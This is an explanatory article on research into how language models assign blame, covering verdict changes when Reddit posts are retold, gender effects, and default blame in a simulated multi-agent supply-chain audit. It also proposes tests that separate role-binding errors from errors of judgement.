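van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether verdicts stay the same when only the telling changes. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum and had a language model rewrite them. Four other models, all from 2024 or 2025, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

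Small changes, such as a different time of day, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's usual phrases altered 21.3%, and retelling it in the third person altered 27.3%.

Binding errors could explain some of the verdict changes in the third-person versions. These versions call the narrator "the main person", which makes sentences such as "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair" harder to follow. But the first-person versions, which keep "I" for the narrator, changed almost as many verdicts.

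The kinds of changes also point to a change in judgement rather than a mix-up of the two parties. Changing the point of view mainly moved verdicts from blaming one party to blaming both or neither, whereas a mix-up should have moved blame from one party to the other. Across all the rewrites, including some that added persuasive remarks, 58% of the altered verdicts changed whether the narrator was found at fault at all.

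Because caffeine made his girlfriend anxious, the narrator of one post had questioned her decision to drink tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When the post was rewritten to include "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed the narrator. Their explanations still described him as the one who had interfered with her decision, so they had not confused the two people. They had apparently treated his confidence as a reason to blame him.

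### The victim's gender

In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts from the forum, varying the genders of the narrator and the other party while keeping the conflict the same. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds that a model blamed the narrator by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one story, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused a male narrator when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

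Even factors this large may change few verdicts. If a model would blame the narrator of a borderline story 10% of the time, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises this to about 51%. The same factor raises the rate from 0.1% to only 0.9% in a clear case. Overall, changing one person's gender altered between 5.2% and 19.1% of the verdicts.

Changing the gender of a romantic partner also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which might affect the verdict for other reasons. But in stories without a romantic relationship, making the other party a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4.

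Binding errors are an unlikely cause. If the models had more trouble telling apart two people of the same gender, the effect of one person's gender should depend on the other's, but Sharma and colleagues found no significant sign of this in any model. The narrator is also "I" in every version, which should make the two people easier to tell apart. The models did rate women as more harmed and less responsible for the conflict than men in the same position, but the researchers do not claim that these ratings caused the verdicts.

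This pattern fits the dyadic theory, in which blame depends on how vulnerable the patient seems. People show a related bias. Xi and Singh found that readers of the forum blamed men more often than women, both when they had written the post and when they were the other party. Asking "Who refused to move?" in all four versions would be a direct test. If the answer is always the narrator but the verdict changes, the error is in judgement.

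### Blaming the first link in a chain

A model can also assign blame by habit. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving the goods in a shop. Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, equally often at each. Every agent reported any problem it detected and where it located the source.

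When the fault was a missing record, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95% of episodes. Always naming the first step would be right 20% of the time, so the model's answers contained almost no information about where the fault began. Arslan tested whether the model was blaming the company that normally produces the missing document. The model blamed the first step in 88% to 98% of cases for each of the four kinds of document, which ruled out that explanation.

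A model that confused neighbouring steps would make different errors depending on where the fault was. Blaming nearly the same step every time looks more like following a default rule, such as "problems start at the beginning". But a model might also use that rule because it had not represented which company did what. Researchers could test for this by first asking the model to list the records each company added, and then asking where the fault began.

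Arslan ran a more decisive test, in which a second model read all the reports and had to find the step where the fault began. In 5,864 episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini, none of the AI agents had named that step. The table compares how often the second model found it in those episodes and in episodes where at least one agent had named it.

| What the second model read | All AI agents wrong | At least one right |
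|---|---|---|
| Reports with the suspected origin | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without that clause | 45.2% | 55.7% |

Deleting one clause helped the second model so much that it must have been able to identify which step was at fault. Most of its additional errors came from accepting the accusation. GPT-5 made the same mistake in a smaller test, where deleting the clause raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1%.

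The second model also accused innocent companies after false alarms. When there was no fault and no AI agent had raised an alarm, it accused nobody in 7,996 episodes. When one of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent company 34.4% of the time. A moderation system that reads a complaint such as "he attacked me" along with the messages it refers to could make the same mistake. Its developers could test this by removing the complaint and checking whether the system still blames the same person.

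### Asking who did what first

A general way to separate the two kinds of error is to ask a model who did what and then who is to blame:

| Who did what | Who is to blame | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Binding error |
| Right | Wrong | Error of judgement, or the model did not use the roles |
| Wrong | Right | Lucky guess, or trouble with the first question |

Asking the first question can change the verdict, however. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of the verdicts on unchanged posts were different. Researchers therefore need a comparison in which the model first answers an equally long question unrelated to roles, such as where and when the event happened. They could also ask the two questions in separate conversations.

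Another option is to tell the model who did what to whom. Suppose a model blames the wrong person in 60 of 200 reports. If adding a sentence about the time and place reduces this to 55, and instead adding a sentence such as "the guard struck the nurse" reduces it to 20, about 35 of the errors probably came from failing to find or use the roles. The remaining 20 are more likely to be errors of judgement. The added sentence should state only who did what to whom, because a word like "attacker" would also imply who is to blame.
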